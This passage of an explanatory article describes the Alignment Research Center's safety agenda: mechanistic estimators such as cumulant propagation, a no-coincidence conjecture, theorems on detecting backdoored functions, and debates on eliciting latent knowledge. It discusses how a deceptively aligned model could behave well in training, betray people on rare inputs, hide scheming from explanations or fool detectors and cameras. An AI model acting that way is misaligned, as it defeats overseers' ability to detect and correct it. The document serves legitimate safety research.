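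This caution is meant for models that may be deceiving their testers, since they would exploit the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones. ARC also forbids this assumption for a network's individual parts, so its researchers cannot conclude that two neurons are linked in general because they were linked on 100 inputs. They may choose at random which cases to examine closely, as long as they draw no conclusion about the rest. The 2024 independence method was not mechanistic by this standard, since it relied on a sample of activations.

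#### When the network has structure

ARC also has a stronger version of the principle that covers every network of a given design. The estimator receives an explanation of the network, and the explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. In roughly the time it takes to run the network on N random inputs, the estimator must be at least as accurate as the average of those N outputs.

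Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 about 49% of the time, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can use it to calculate the correct figure without running the circuit. If instead only ten of the inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, the explanation can identify those ten and the estimator can check every combination. If it only has time to check 512, it can assume half of the rest give 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

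An explanation could simply contain the right average without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts, fixes one at random, and asks for the average over the other. The fixed part has too many possible values for a short explanation to list the average for each.

ARC aims only to match sampling across networks in general, because some networks are so close to random that no method can do much better. It expects an estimator good enough for those networks to do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to use.

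### Cumulant propagation

The most developed estimator so far is for multilayer perceptrons. In these simple networks, each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed function to each sum, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs.

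A very small network shows how this is possible. Suppose the inputs x and y are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One neuron calculates 0.6x + 0.8y and another calculates 1.2x − 1.6y. These sums also follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The average of such a curve after ReLU is about 0.4 times its standard deviation, so the neurons' average outputs are about 0.4 and 0.8. If the network's output is three times the first neuron's output minus the second's, its average is about 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

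Deeper networks are harder because ReLU cuts off half of each bell curve, and neurons that share inputs are no longer independent. Cumulant propagation keeps track of this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution in increasing detail. Those of order one are averages. Those of order two are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how far they vary together. Higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method has four steps:

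1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent bell curves like those above, these are all zero except the variances, which are 1.
2. Wherever the network multiplies by weights, use an exact formula to update the cumulants.
3. Wherever it applies ReLU or a similar function, approximate that function with a series of polynomials and estimate the new cumulants from them. Ignore almost everything above some chosen order K.
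4. Repeat this for every layer, then read off the averages at the output.

Ignoring the higher orders is a more refined presumption of independence. When K is 2, for example, the method tracks how pairs of neurons vary together and presumes that groups of three have no further relationship.

#### Error and cost

In a wide random network, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. When K is 3, doubling the width reduces the squared error about eightfold. But a higher K requires more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 cumulants of order two and almost 17 million of order three, if you count every ordering separately.

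The obvious version of the method fails because the terms relating a neuron to itself stay large however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues calculate these terms more carefully and, when K is odd, also track one number that summarises the next order. When they left out these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

They proved that their fastest version can reach a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes about n times as long, with time proportional to n²/ε². The result holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error. The proof also requires the activation function in each layer to be a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the method still worked in experiments that used it.

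In networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The theory predicts that they would outperform sampling again in a wider network, but Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. They measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, but in their current code, some minor operations take up most of the running time.

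#### Rare events and training

Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed their networks so that the average output was the probability of a value exceeding 3. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Estimating from that many samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer (about one in 570,000). It outperformed every alternative they tried for events as rare as nearly one in 57 million.

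This is much better evidence for ARC's approach than the 2024 experiment, since the method uses only the weights and wins by a wide margin. But the networks were untrained, and their random weights behave like many small, unrelated quantities, which suits the presumption of independence unusually well. Training creates relationships between the weights, so the guarantees don't apply to trained networks.

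In a small test, the researchers used the estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

ARC has found similar estimators for a few other random problems, such as the chance that a random logical formula is true. ARC says it opened a contest with AIcrowd in 2026 for people to improve on its methods for random perceptrons.

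Wu and colleagues also repeat a much broader conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any method of estimation if it has access to the process that produced the network. If this is true, someone could reason about the rules of chess and two programs' strategies to estimate how often one program would beat the other, without having them play.

### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC's pipeline, as one of its researchers described it in 2026, would use such estimates to train a powerful AI:

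1. Watch the model during training and detect structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Adjust the model to lower this estimate, and continue until it is acceptably small.

The adjustments are possible because an estimate such as the one from cumulant propagation changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can optimise it. Ordinary training can discourage a behaviour only after it has appeared in a sample. Training on the estimate could make a catastrophe less likely without the model ever causing one, even in a simulation.

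ARC wants an estimator that remains accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimate of their danger. If it underestimated the danger of certain models, this training might produce one of them instead of a safe model.

Calculating the probability of a catastrophe also requires a precise definition of one. ARC suggests starting with a detector made from existing models, such as several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate each output. A more capable model might fool them, and then even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would leave out the catastrophes it missed. The SmartVault's owners similarly could not rely on footage of a diamond. ARC's answer was anomaly detection, which is now largely on hold.

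The inputs are another difficulty. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how many people will ask it for homework help and how many for relationship advice, so researchers have to measure that by sampling. ARC allows sampling here because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and may have shaped it to fool them, while nothing has shaped the questions people ask in that way. Researchers could estimate the distribution of inputs from samples, then calculate mechanistically what the model does with it. This reasoning is less convincing for attackers, who choose their inputs to make a model fail. ARC had spent very little time on real data by 2026.

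The pipeline would also be useless if explanations took too long to find. ARC hopes that a program could build the explanation as the model trains, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small expense if it helps avoid a catastrophe.

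## Can such explanations be found for a trained network?

ARC doesn't know yet. Its plan works only if every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, and if a program can find that explanation with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC has a precise conjecture about whether explanations exist. It has less to say about how to find them, and even a short explanation can be as hard to find as the key to a good cipher.

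### Does every behaviour have a reason?

Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11% instead, they would call it an outrageous coincidence and look for a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalized this habit into the no-coincidence principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason can be an informal argument that makes the coincidence unsurprising, even if nobody can turn it into a proof.

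ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, so something in its weights should account for the difference.

ARC expects a reason only when there are far more coincidences than luck would produce. Ten bits are enough to write down 1,024 different statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true by luck, about ten of them will be, so coincidences that small don't need a reason.

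The principle is too vague to test, so in 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed an exact version. It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never send two different inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

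e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have this property anyway. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and that sentence is a complete explanation. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that somebody could point out briefly. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and that behaves as follows:

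- For every circuit with the property, some fairly short advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

"Fast" and "fairly short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The program is allowed some mistakes because ARC wants it to check heuristic arguments as well as proofs. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the rest. Only the other 2n bits matter. When the last n of them are zeros, the remaining n can be set in 2ⁿ ways, and each setting has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. On average one setting will do so, which leaves about a 37% chance that none will. The program has to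 accept circuits like this because some of them have the property, so it will sometimes be wrong. De Bona proved in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so the exact figure of 99% may not matter much.

#### What would count against it

ARC's main evidence comes from mathematics. Its researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed no more complicated than the statement. The former ARC researcher who criticised anomaly detection has pointed out an exception, the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers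 could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to saying that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

The computational version would fail if some circuits had the property but no short advice could distinguish them from ordinary random circuits. ARC suspects that if its conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

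The conjecture might also be true for a trivial reason. ARC's first version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a program could check that well enough by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. ARC accepts that a similar shortcut might make the present version trivially true, and says it would then revise the wording. If the conjecture proved false for a deeper reason, ARC might lose confidence that networks can be explained and change direction.

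### What a scrambled program can hide

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble programs so that if two of them behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. This is called indistinguishability obfuscation. A network scrambled this way might have a simple explanation that nobody could recover from its weights.

To study how much scrambling could hide, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed a game between an attacker and a defender:

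1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution, the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

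The defender can read the function's full description. The attacker cannot choose the trigger. If it could, it could take two nearly identical functions, pick an input on which they disagree, and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than guessing.

#### With unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a class of VC dimension d, the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% chance it would have by guessing. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, d × ε is one in a million, and the defender almost always wins.

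The defender can win by learning several new functions, each from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, and taking a vote of their answers on the input in question. Inputs affected by the backdoor are so rare that most samples contain none, so the vote usually recovers the original function's answer. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, the defender raises an alarm. The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently.

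#### With realistic computation

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for circuits in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose answers look random but come from a secret key. After learning the trigger, the attacker alters the key so that it gives no information about the right answer for that input, inserts the opposite answer, and scrambles the circuit again. The defender can see the circuit's answer for the trigger but can't tell whether it is the original one.

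Decision trees are an encouraging exception. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a checks in the original tree and b checks in the backdoored one, then the backdoor also changes the answer on every input that follows both paths. These inputs make up at least 1 in 2^(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves must be at least 20 checks deep. The trigger is random, so it has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching such a deep leaf in the original tree. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

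So the defender only has to flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 questions down. ARC calls this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the tree reached its answer and never runs the tree on another input. It is also much faster than learning a new tree.

Extending the idea to other functions is difficult. In a formula built from AND and OR gates, the defender can't always detect a backdoor by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read, who helped with the paper, found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input, even though every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

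### From backdoors to deception

A deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored function because it acts like a cooperative model except on rare inputs that reveal it is no longer in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains what the theorems would mean for such a model.

If the two models differed often, ordinary training would remove the bad behaviour, so ε is probably small enough for a defender with unlimited computation to win. ARC finds this only slightly reassuring, because learning new models from the suspect one could reproduce the deception, just as a similar learning process first produced it. A deceptive model would also use careful reasoning, rather than chance, to determine when to betray people. A mechanistic defence might carry over better if it could detect the reasoning the model uses to conclude that it is in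 training, but ARC has few examples of such defences.

The result on scrambled circuits is also only suggestive. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the attacker's construction. Trained networks, which researchers already find very hard to read, might still be scrambled in a looser sense. But the attacker in the proof would lose immediately to a defender who had the original secret key, and developers have something comparable because they can watch all of training. This suggests that people might detect deception even in a scrambled network, but nobody has proved a version of the result where the defender sees how the function was made.

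### Recording structure as training adds it

ARC now thinks that getting reliable explanations requires watching the network train. Suppose a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. ARC would like to add that fact, as the model learns it, to the advice its estimator uses. If the model later had a harmful plan that relied on the chemical, the estimated chance of a catastrophe would take the fact into account, even if no human knew it. Arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting all such facts from the finished network could be infeasible.

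This resembles Christiano's 2022 reply to Soares, except that advice, rather than a reporter, now grows alongside the model, and nobody has to translate the advice into words. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest because of how it is built. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this description very loosely correct.

ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description. This is attractive because a short program could reproduce all of a trained network's weights. For AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the program would contain the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used. But anyone using this description would have to repeat the training. ARC therefore imagines a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

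Watching training is also a problem because a developer may want to adapt a model that it trained years ago without recording the process. The former researcher believed ARC accepted that this could make the plan unworkable unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch. He was also daunted by how general the explanation would have to be. Models spend most of their training learning to predict text, so ARC would have to explain how a model predicts text well, in a form that ARC could later adapt to explain why a diamond appears on camera.

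### How to notice a plan that changes nothing

A search for explanations needs a score, just as training does. Scoring explanations by how well they account for the network's success on its training data is an obvious choice, but it could miss a hidden plan to betray people after deployment, because such a plan may have no effect on that success. Mentioning the plan would then not raise an explanation's score, and the search might use all its computation to explain what the network knows about subjects like grammar and geography.

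In its earlier plans, ARC expected that explaining every aspect of a model would be too hard, and wanted to focus on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. It called the problem of how to do this "capacity allocation". The former researcher, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued after he left that the problem might have no solution.

He began with a fact that can't be explained from the network alone. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear in that order in its training data. The full reason includes the 2008 election and everything that led to it, but none of that is in the weights. ARC calls such facts empirical regularities, and explanations have to include them as unexplained assumptions. If "the model behaves nicely when asked" can also be assumed as a fact about the data, explanations will never reveal deception.

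Demanding deeper explanations for everything would not work either. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A score that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. This might take far more computation than training the model did, and the search could run out of computation before it reached anything dangerous. The explanation should therefore go exactly as deep as the model's own knowledge, but the former researcher wasn't sure that "what the model knows" was definite enough to build into a score.

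ARC had considered starting from catastrophic actions instead. A slow but trusted AI would judge whether each of the model's actions was catastrophic, and the search would try to explain why it so rarely judged one to be. This should direct effort to the parts of the model that matter for safety. But ARC had no method for tracing the judgment back through the trusted AI to those parts, and the former researcher thought this approach made the problem hardly any easier.

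One defender of the plan answered that gradient descent already solves a version of capacity allocation. A network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule by lowering its error, and a search for explanations guided by a well-designed score might do the same. Since a model deceives people for a reason, the search would not leave its good behaviour unexplained.

The former researcher was not persuaded. Training only has to find what improves performance, which may include scheming. The search for explanations has to uncover scheming reliably, even though doing so doesn't improve performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't improve it either. This is a serious objection to any score based on training performance alone. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, while ARC's staff usually said 10–20%. But he thought ARC might well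 discover a useful technique along the way.

### What changed after the criticism

Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed that the plan was daunting. He thought the best case for the research rested on the more limited goal of developing a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something, just as a complete human-readable account of a network would be, even if ARC's plans for anomaly detection and rare failures didn't work out as described.

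The former researcher replied that even this goal required a way of handling empirical regularities. Hilton discussed this with others and decided it was basically right, because any realistic model that is hard to align will have learned from real data. The only exception his colleagues could think of was estimating how often a precisely defined catastrophe happens on precisely defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Hilton still expected the problem of empirical regularities to become more concrete once ARC had defined a heuristic explanation, but he now thought it was worth working on both at once.

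After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano wrote that the plan no longer seemed to need capacity allocation for explanations. ARC had previously been willing to treat some facts about computations as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was worrying, because "the model tells the truth" might then also count as a brute fact. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. If a program plays chess against a known opponent, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

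Finding such an explanation is possible in principle because ARC now separates structure from detail. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single explanation, roughly a trillion numbers long, that records the structure training produced. The estimator would work out unstructured details only when a question required them, and would use more computation to get a more accurate answer. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. Nobody would have to choose in advance which behaviours to explain.

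If this worked, it would answer the objection about hidden plans. The plan would have been learned in training and stored in the weights, so an explanation of all the learned structure would include it. But this requires explaining all of that structure, which ARC had recently thought too hard. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. He also thought the new claims were easier to prove wrong, so ARC should succeed or fail faster. The former researcher said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

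### Facts that come from outside the network

ARC's plan to learn about real inputs from samples, and to calculate only what the model does with them, works well in simple cases.

Suppose each input is a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, and a model fails whenever the number exceeds 3. If the true average is 0, the failure rate is about 0.13%. A hundred samples will probably contain no failures, so counting failures would suggest a rate of zero. But the same samples can be used to estimate the average to within about 0.1, which implies a failure rate between 0.1% and 0.2%.

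The calculation works because the shape of the curve is known, but real text has no simple shape. ARC would need at least a rough idea of which kinds of distribution are possible, perhaps those that an image or text generator of a given design could produce. Using a trained generator to define the inputs precisely doesn't remove the difficulty, because the generator also learned from real data, and ARC would then have to explain it.

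Christiano would limit brute facts by preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, so ARC can accept it as a fact about the data. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should derive it from simpler facts. Christiano suggests learning whichever facts are needed to predict the model's training error, though ARC has not tested this idea. Gradient descent works by lowering that error, so these facts should include at least everything the model could have learned about the world.

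The same approach might cover tools. If a model uses a calculator, the explanation can include the learned fact that calculators give correct answers. People and other AIs are harder. Most of us explain the food in a supermarket by saying that competent staff want to stock the shelves, without knowing how they do it. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains a camera showing a real diamond and a rigged camera equally well. If an AI hires people or builds another AI, an explanation based on those helpers' goals could leave out how they achieved them. Christiano agreed that ARC can't guarantee the good behaviour of an AI that another AI builds, and said ARC would offer AIs that do research the same help as human researchers.

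### No worked example yet

Wu and colleagues' estimators are for random networks. To do as well on a trained network, ARC has to find the structure that training added and turn it into advice for an estimator.

Around the end of 2024, ARC was trying to do this for small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The task has an exact definition, so empirical regularities from the outside world don't complicate the explanation. ARC wanted to calculate each network's accuracy from its weights and then check the result by sampling. The former researcher said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different tasks of this kind. He would learn much less from a method that worked only for second-largest numbers, since it might depend on peculiarities of that task.

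By 2026, ARC had no such method. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, an ARC researcher writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has no list of the kinds of structure that can occur, no good way to write them down, and only a partial idea of what an estimator should do with them. He thinks finding good small examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

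## What would a solution give to interpretability and to correction?

A solution to ELK would give interpretability researchers a test for what a pattern inside a network means. It would also let overseers learn the plain consequences of a plan before approving it, but it would not make an AI willing to be stopped. ARC's newer research could also produce an alarm or an estimated failure rate, each of which would help with correction differently.

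### Two neurons for one diamond

Suppose an engineer studying the SmartVault's predictor finds a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room. She could connect an alarm to it and wouldn't need a reporter. But another neuron might be active whenever a person watching the footage would think the diamond was in the room. The two agree on every case she can label, so she can't tell from their activity which one she has found.

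Suppose a simple network has one neuron for the diamond itself and another for what a human believes about it. The first should help determine what the camera will show, while the second should depend on what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues thought that checking how a neuron relates to other neurons might therefore rule out the wrong one.

In the hard cases, "diamond" is a complicated function of many parts, and a researcher who can combine parts freely will find combinations that fit by luck. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons that turn on and off as unpredictably as coin flips, and she has 20 labelled cases. The chance that even one neuron matches all 20 labels is about 0.1%. But she might try rules such as "the diamond is there if an odd number of these three neurons are on". There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons, and about 158 of the resulting rules would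 match every label without having anything to do with diamonds. More labels would eliminate these rules, but not a rule that tracks whether people believe the diamond is there, because people can label only the cases they understand.

Researchers choose between interpretations of a network by checking that their readings of different parts fit together and by judging whether a reading finds a concept in the network or invents it. These judgements serve the same purpose as the penalties in ARC's report. Christiano and colleagues argue that defining these judgements fully would give a plausible solution to ELK, which developers could use to train a reporter or to automate interpretability. Without such a definition, nobody will know whether methods that work on today's models will work on more powerful ones.

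ARC saw ELK and interpretability as very closely related problems that people approached differently. ARC wanted a method that would work on any network, while interpretability researchers mostly study how existing networks store knowledge and hope to extend what they learn as models improve.

### Explanations for people and for calculation

Interpretability researchers usually explain a network in words, such as "this neuron detects curves", and the explanation is useful if other people can follow it. ARC wants a mathematical explanation that a program can find and use in calculations, even if nobody can read it.

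To write a compact proof, a person first works out what a network is doing and then turns that understanding into a guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest of several numbers. They trained the networks from 151 random starting points and used 102 proof strategies to prove lower limits on their accuracy. ARC supported the work.

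The longest proof involves running the network on every possible input. If an input is four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs between these extremes can skip most of the checking by using facts about how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that a more faithful understanding led to tighter limits.

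In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross discusses judging interpretability by whether it helps people prove things they care about. Two researchers with rival explanations of a network could each try to write a proof, then compare the proofs' lengths and the limits they establish.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies "compounding structureless noise" as a key difficulty. This noise consists of small effects with no pattern that a proof can use. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and ten of these effects each raise or lower the margin by 0.2. A proof has to allow for all ten lowering it, for a total of 2, so it can't guarantee the right answer. But if the direction of each effect is as random as a coin flip, the effects overturn the answer only about 5% of the time. This is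 partly why ARC prefers heuristic explanations to proofs for large networks.

By 2026, ARC's working definition of an explanation, for a network trained to lower some error score, was a mechanistic estimate of that score. Suppose a network correctly finds the second-largest number in a list 96% of the time, and somebody explains that it keeps track of the two largest numbers so far. This account fits the network's successes but not its failures, and an explanation in ARC's sense has to predict both.

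ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks on which people can try this. The networks are trained on algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC released them during a debate about whether interpretability researchers should aim for full understanding or for practical results. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, an outside summary, the largest network ARC more or less fully understands has only 32 parameters.

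Other researchers had tried to fully understand small networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, or check whether brackets balance. *AlgZoo* argues that the field is still not close to fully understanding ARC's examples, and that a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions. By that measure, ARC's kind of explanation is also very far from working on large models.

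Even with a perfect estimate, the engineer could not tell whether the neuron she had found represented a diamond or a human's belief that there is a diamond. She could swap the labels "diamond" and "a human thinks there is a diamond" throughout an explanation without changing any number in the calculation. An accurate estimate is evidence that an explanation accounts for what the network does, but a solution to ELK also has to connect the explanation to what people mean. ARC used anomaly detection to avoid having to make that connection.

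### Does interpretability need a theory first?

In October 2024, ARC published an overview that presented heuristic explanations as the foundation of its research, including its plans for ELK and for preventing deceptive alignment. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has a background in mathematics, objected that they were not yet ready for that role. He compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of building a theory of physics on cellular automata, which are grids that change by simple rules, as in the Game of Life. Heuristic explanations, like cellular automata, can be interesting and useful without being the foundation of everything else.

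Vaintrob also wanted ARC to try its ideas on particular features of real networks. For example, a network that recognises or draws cats has to handle the random texture of fur, and ARC had not said which of the network's quantities should count as independent in that case.

Jacob Hilton replied that this was probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since work on heuristic explanations began. He listed four commitments ARC might make, from the least to the most specific:

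- Explanations should be mathematical and not rely on stories told in words.
- They should fit ARC's ideas about information, such as surprise accounting.
- They should be based loosely on assumptions of independence.
- They should obey more specific rules for estimators.

Hilton felt comfortable defending the first. He called the second promising and the third a reasonable best guess, but thought ARC had focused too much on the fourth.

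He defended mathematical explanations by arguing that stories will fail when an AI has concepts people have no words for, and that this may already be happening. He also thought interpretability had done little so far to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Training builds a network automatically, in small steps that follow mathematical rules, so a program might be able to build an explanation in a similar way. He noted that this argument doesn't apply to biological brains.

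Vaintrob answered that practical success was too strict a test for a young science. By that test, Darwin would have deserved no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. He agreed that an eventual explanation of AI would probably be too complicated to tell as a simple story, but he expected the right mathematics to come from working outwards from real examples. Physicists, for example, noticed that some different systems behave similarly, then worked out which systems the pattern applies to. That work contributed to theories now used in making computer chips.

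Vaintrob also questioned whether a theory must avoid assumptions about real networks to be safe. A theory that assumes some quantity is exactly zero fails if training changes that quantity even slightly. But a theory might require only that the quantity stay small, so that the theory survives small changes and fails noticeably after large ones. He thought assumptions of this kind could lead to better mathematics than assuming nothing. This directly challenges ARC's worst-case standard, although someone would still have to show that dangerous models satisfy the assumption.

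The participants also disagreed about how much interpretability had achieved. Sparse autoencoders divide a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Vaintrob thought it significant that these features are usually easier to understand than the ones older statistical methods find. Another participant pointed out that each feature covers only a tiny part of what the network does. By one measure, human-written explanations of all the features would recover about 0% of the computation that went into training. Vaintrob accepted this, but still thought the features had taught researchers something about networks.

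Even without a general theory, researchers now have some useful tools, including Wang and colleagues' 2025 lie detector and EleutherAI's detectors for "quirky" models. But a tool that works well on one model may do much worse on another.

ARC's 2026 estimators strengthen Hilton's side for random networks, where mathematics can now outperform sampling without any story about what the network is doing. They don't resolve Vaintrob's question about cat fur, because nobody has extended them to the structure that training adds. Current interpretability is more useful to a developer who can check a tool against known answers, while a solution to ELK would matter most when the developer has no such answers.

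### Plain questions about the future

People correcting an AI could use a solution to ELK without seeing an explanation of the network. Christiano and colleagues thought narrow elicitation had a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely, provided people used the answers well.

Suppose a woman is shown predicted footage of her family eating dinner next week. She assumes that they will be safe and that a working camera will be filming them. But the camera might be pointing at a screen, or the figures might be machines built to look like her family. Her family might even be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these scenes would look normal only because somebody had deliberately made it look that way.

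Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the ordinary history from all the others, but it doesn't have to explain the others. Suppose somebody had replaced the family with machines by a method that the person judging the plan couldn't understand. The AI could tell her that the resemblance was chance or that something beyond her understanding had happened, and either answer would warn her not to approve the plan.

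The same rule covers cases in which an AI doesn't share a human concept. An AI might represent a chair as a constantly changing pattern in physical fields. If nothing has happened to the chair and somebody asks whether it is the same one as a minute ago, the AI should still say yes. If somebody has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, the AI must not claim that nobody touched the chair and that this is why it looks the same.

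Such questions cannot reveal everything. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and a tiny machine in his brain makes him say 7. ARC would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since people don't expect a better one for such a choice. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and the machine supplies "Paris" because it has replaced the part of Bob's brain that knew the answer. The explanation that Bob remembered it from school would then be plainly false. Narrow elicitation protects the explanations people already rely on, but a deliberate plan can still hide in anything they normally attribute to chance.

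### Locking the door

Judging a plan's effects over centuries takes more than plain answers. People might need to decide, for example, whether an alien form of life matters morally, and to do so with ideas that nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted people to judge only the near future and leave harder questions to later versions of themselves. This is a form of indirect normativity, in which an AI's goal is whatever a process of reflection would eventually favour, so nobody has to list the right values in advance.

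Their delegation scheme works roughly like this:

1. The AI predicts the futures that would follow from different actions. Each contains a version of the user tomorrow.
2. The user asks plain questions about these people and picks the one she would most trust to make decisions.
3. The AI predicts which later person that future self would pick after asking similar questions.
4. It repeats this many times, then chooses the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best.

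Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock the user's door tonight. The user asks what would happen to her by tomorrow in each case. The AI says she would be alive and unhurt either way but would miss a meal if the door stayed unlocked. In ARC's example, the missed meal is a reason to trust the future self behind the locked door. The user doesn't have to work out how the lock would affect the rest of her life, because tomorrow's self would choose between versions of herself on the following day, and so on.

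Her choice depends on getting honest answers and asking the right questions. A human simulator might report that she had eaten breakfast when the footage showed an actor in her place. Even a direct translator would let her make a bad choice if she forgot to ask whether she could open the door from the inside.

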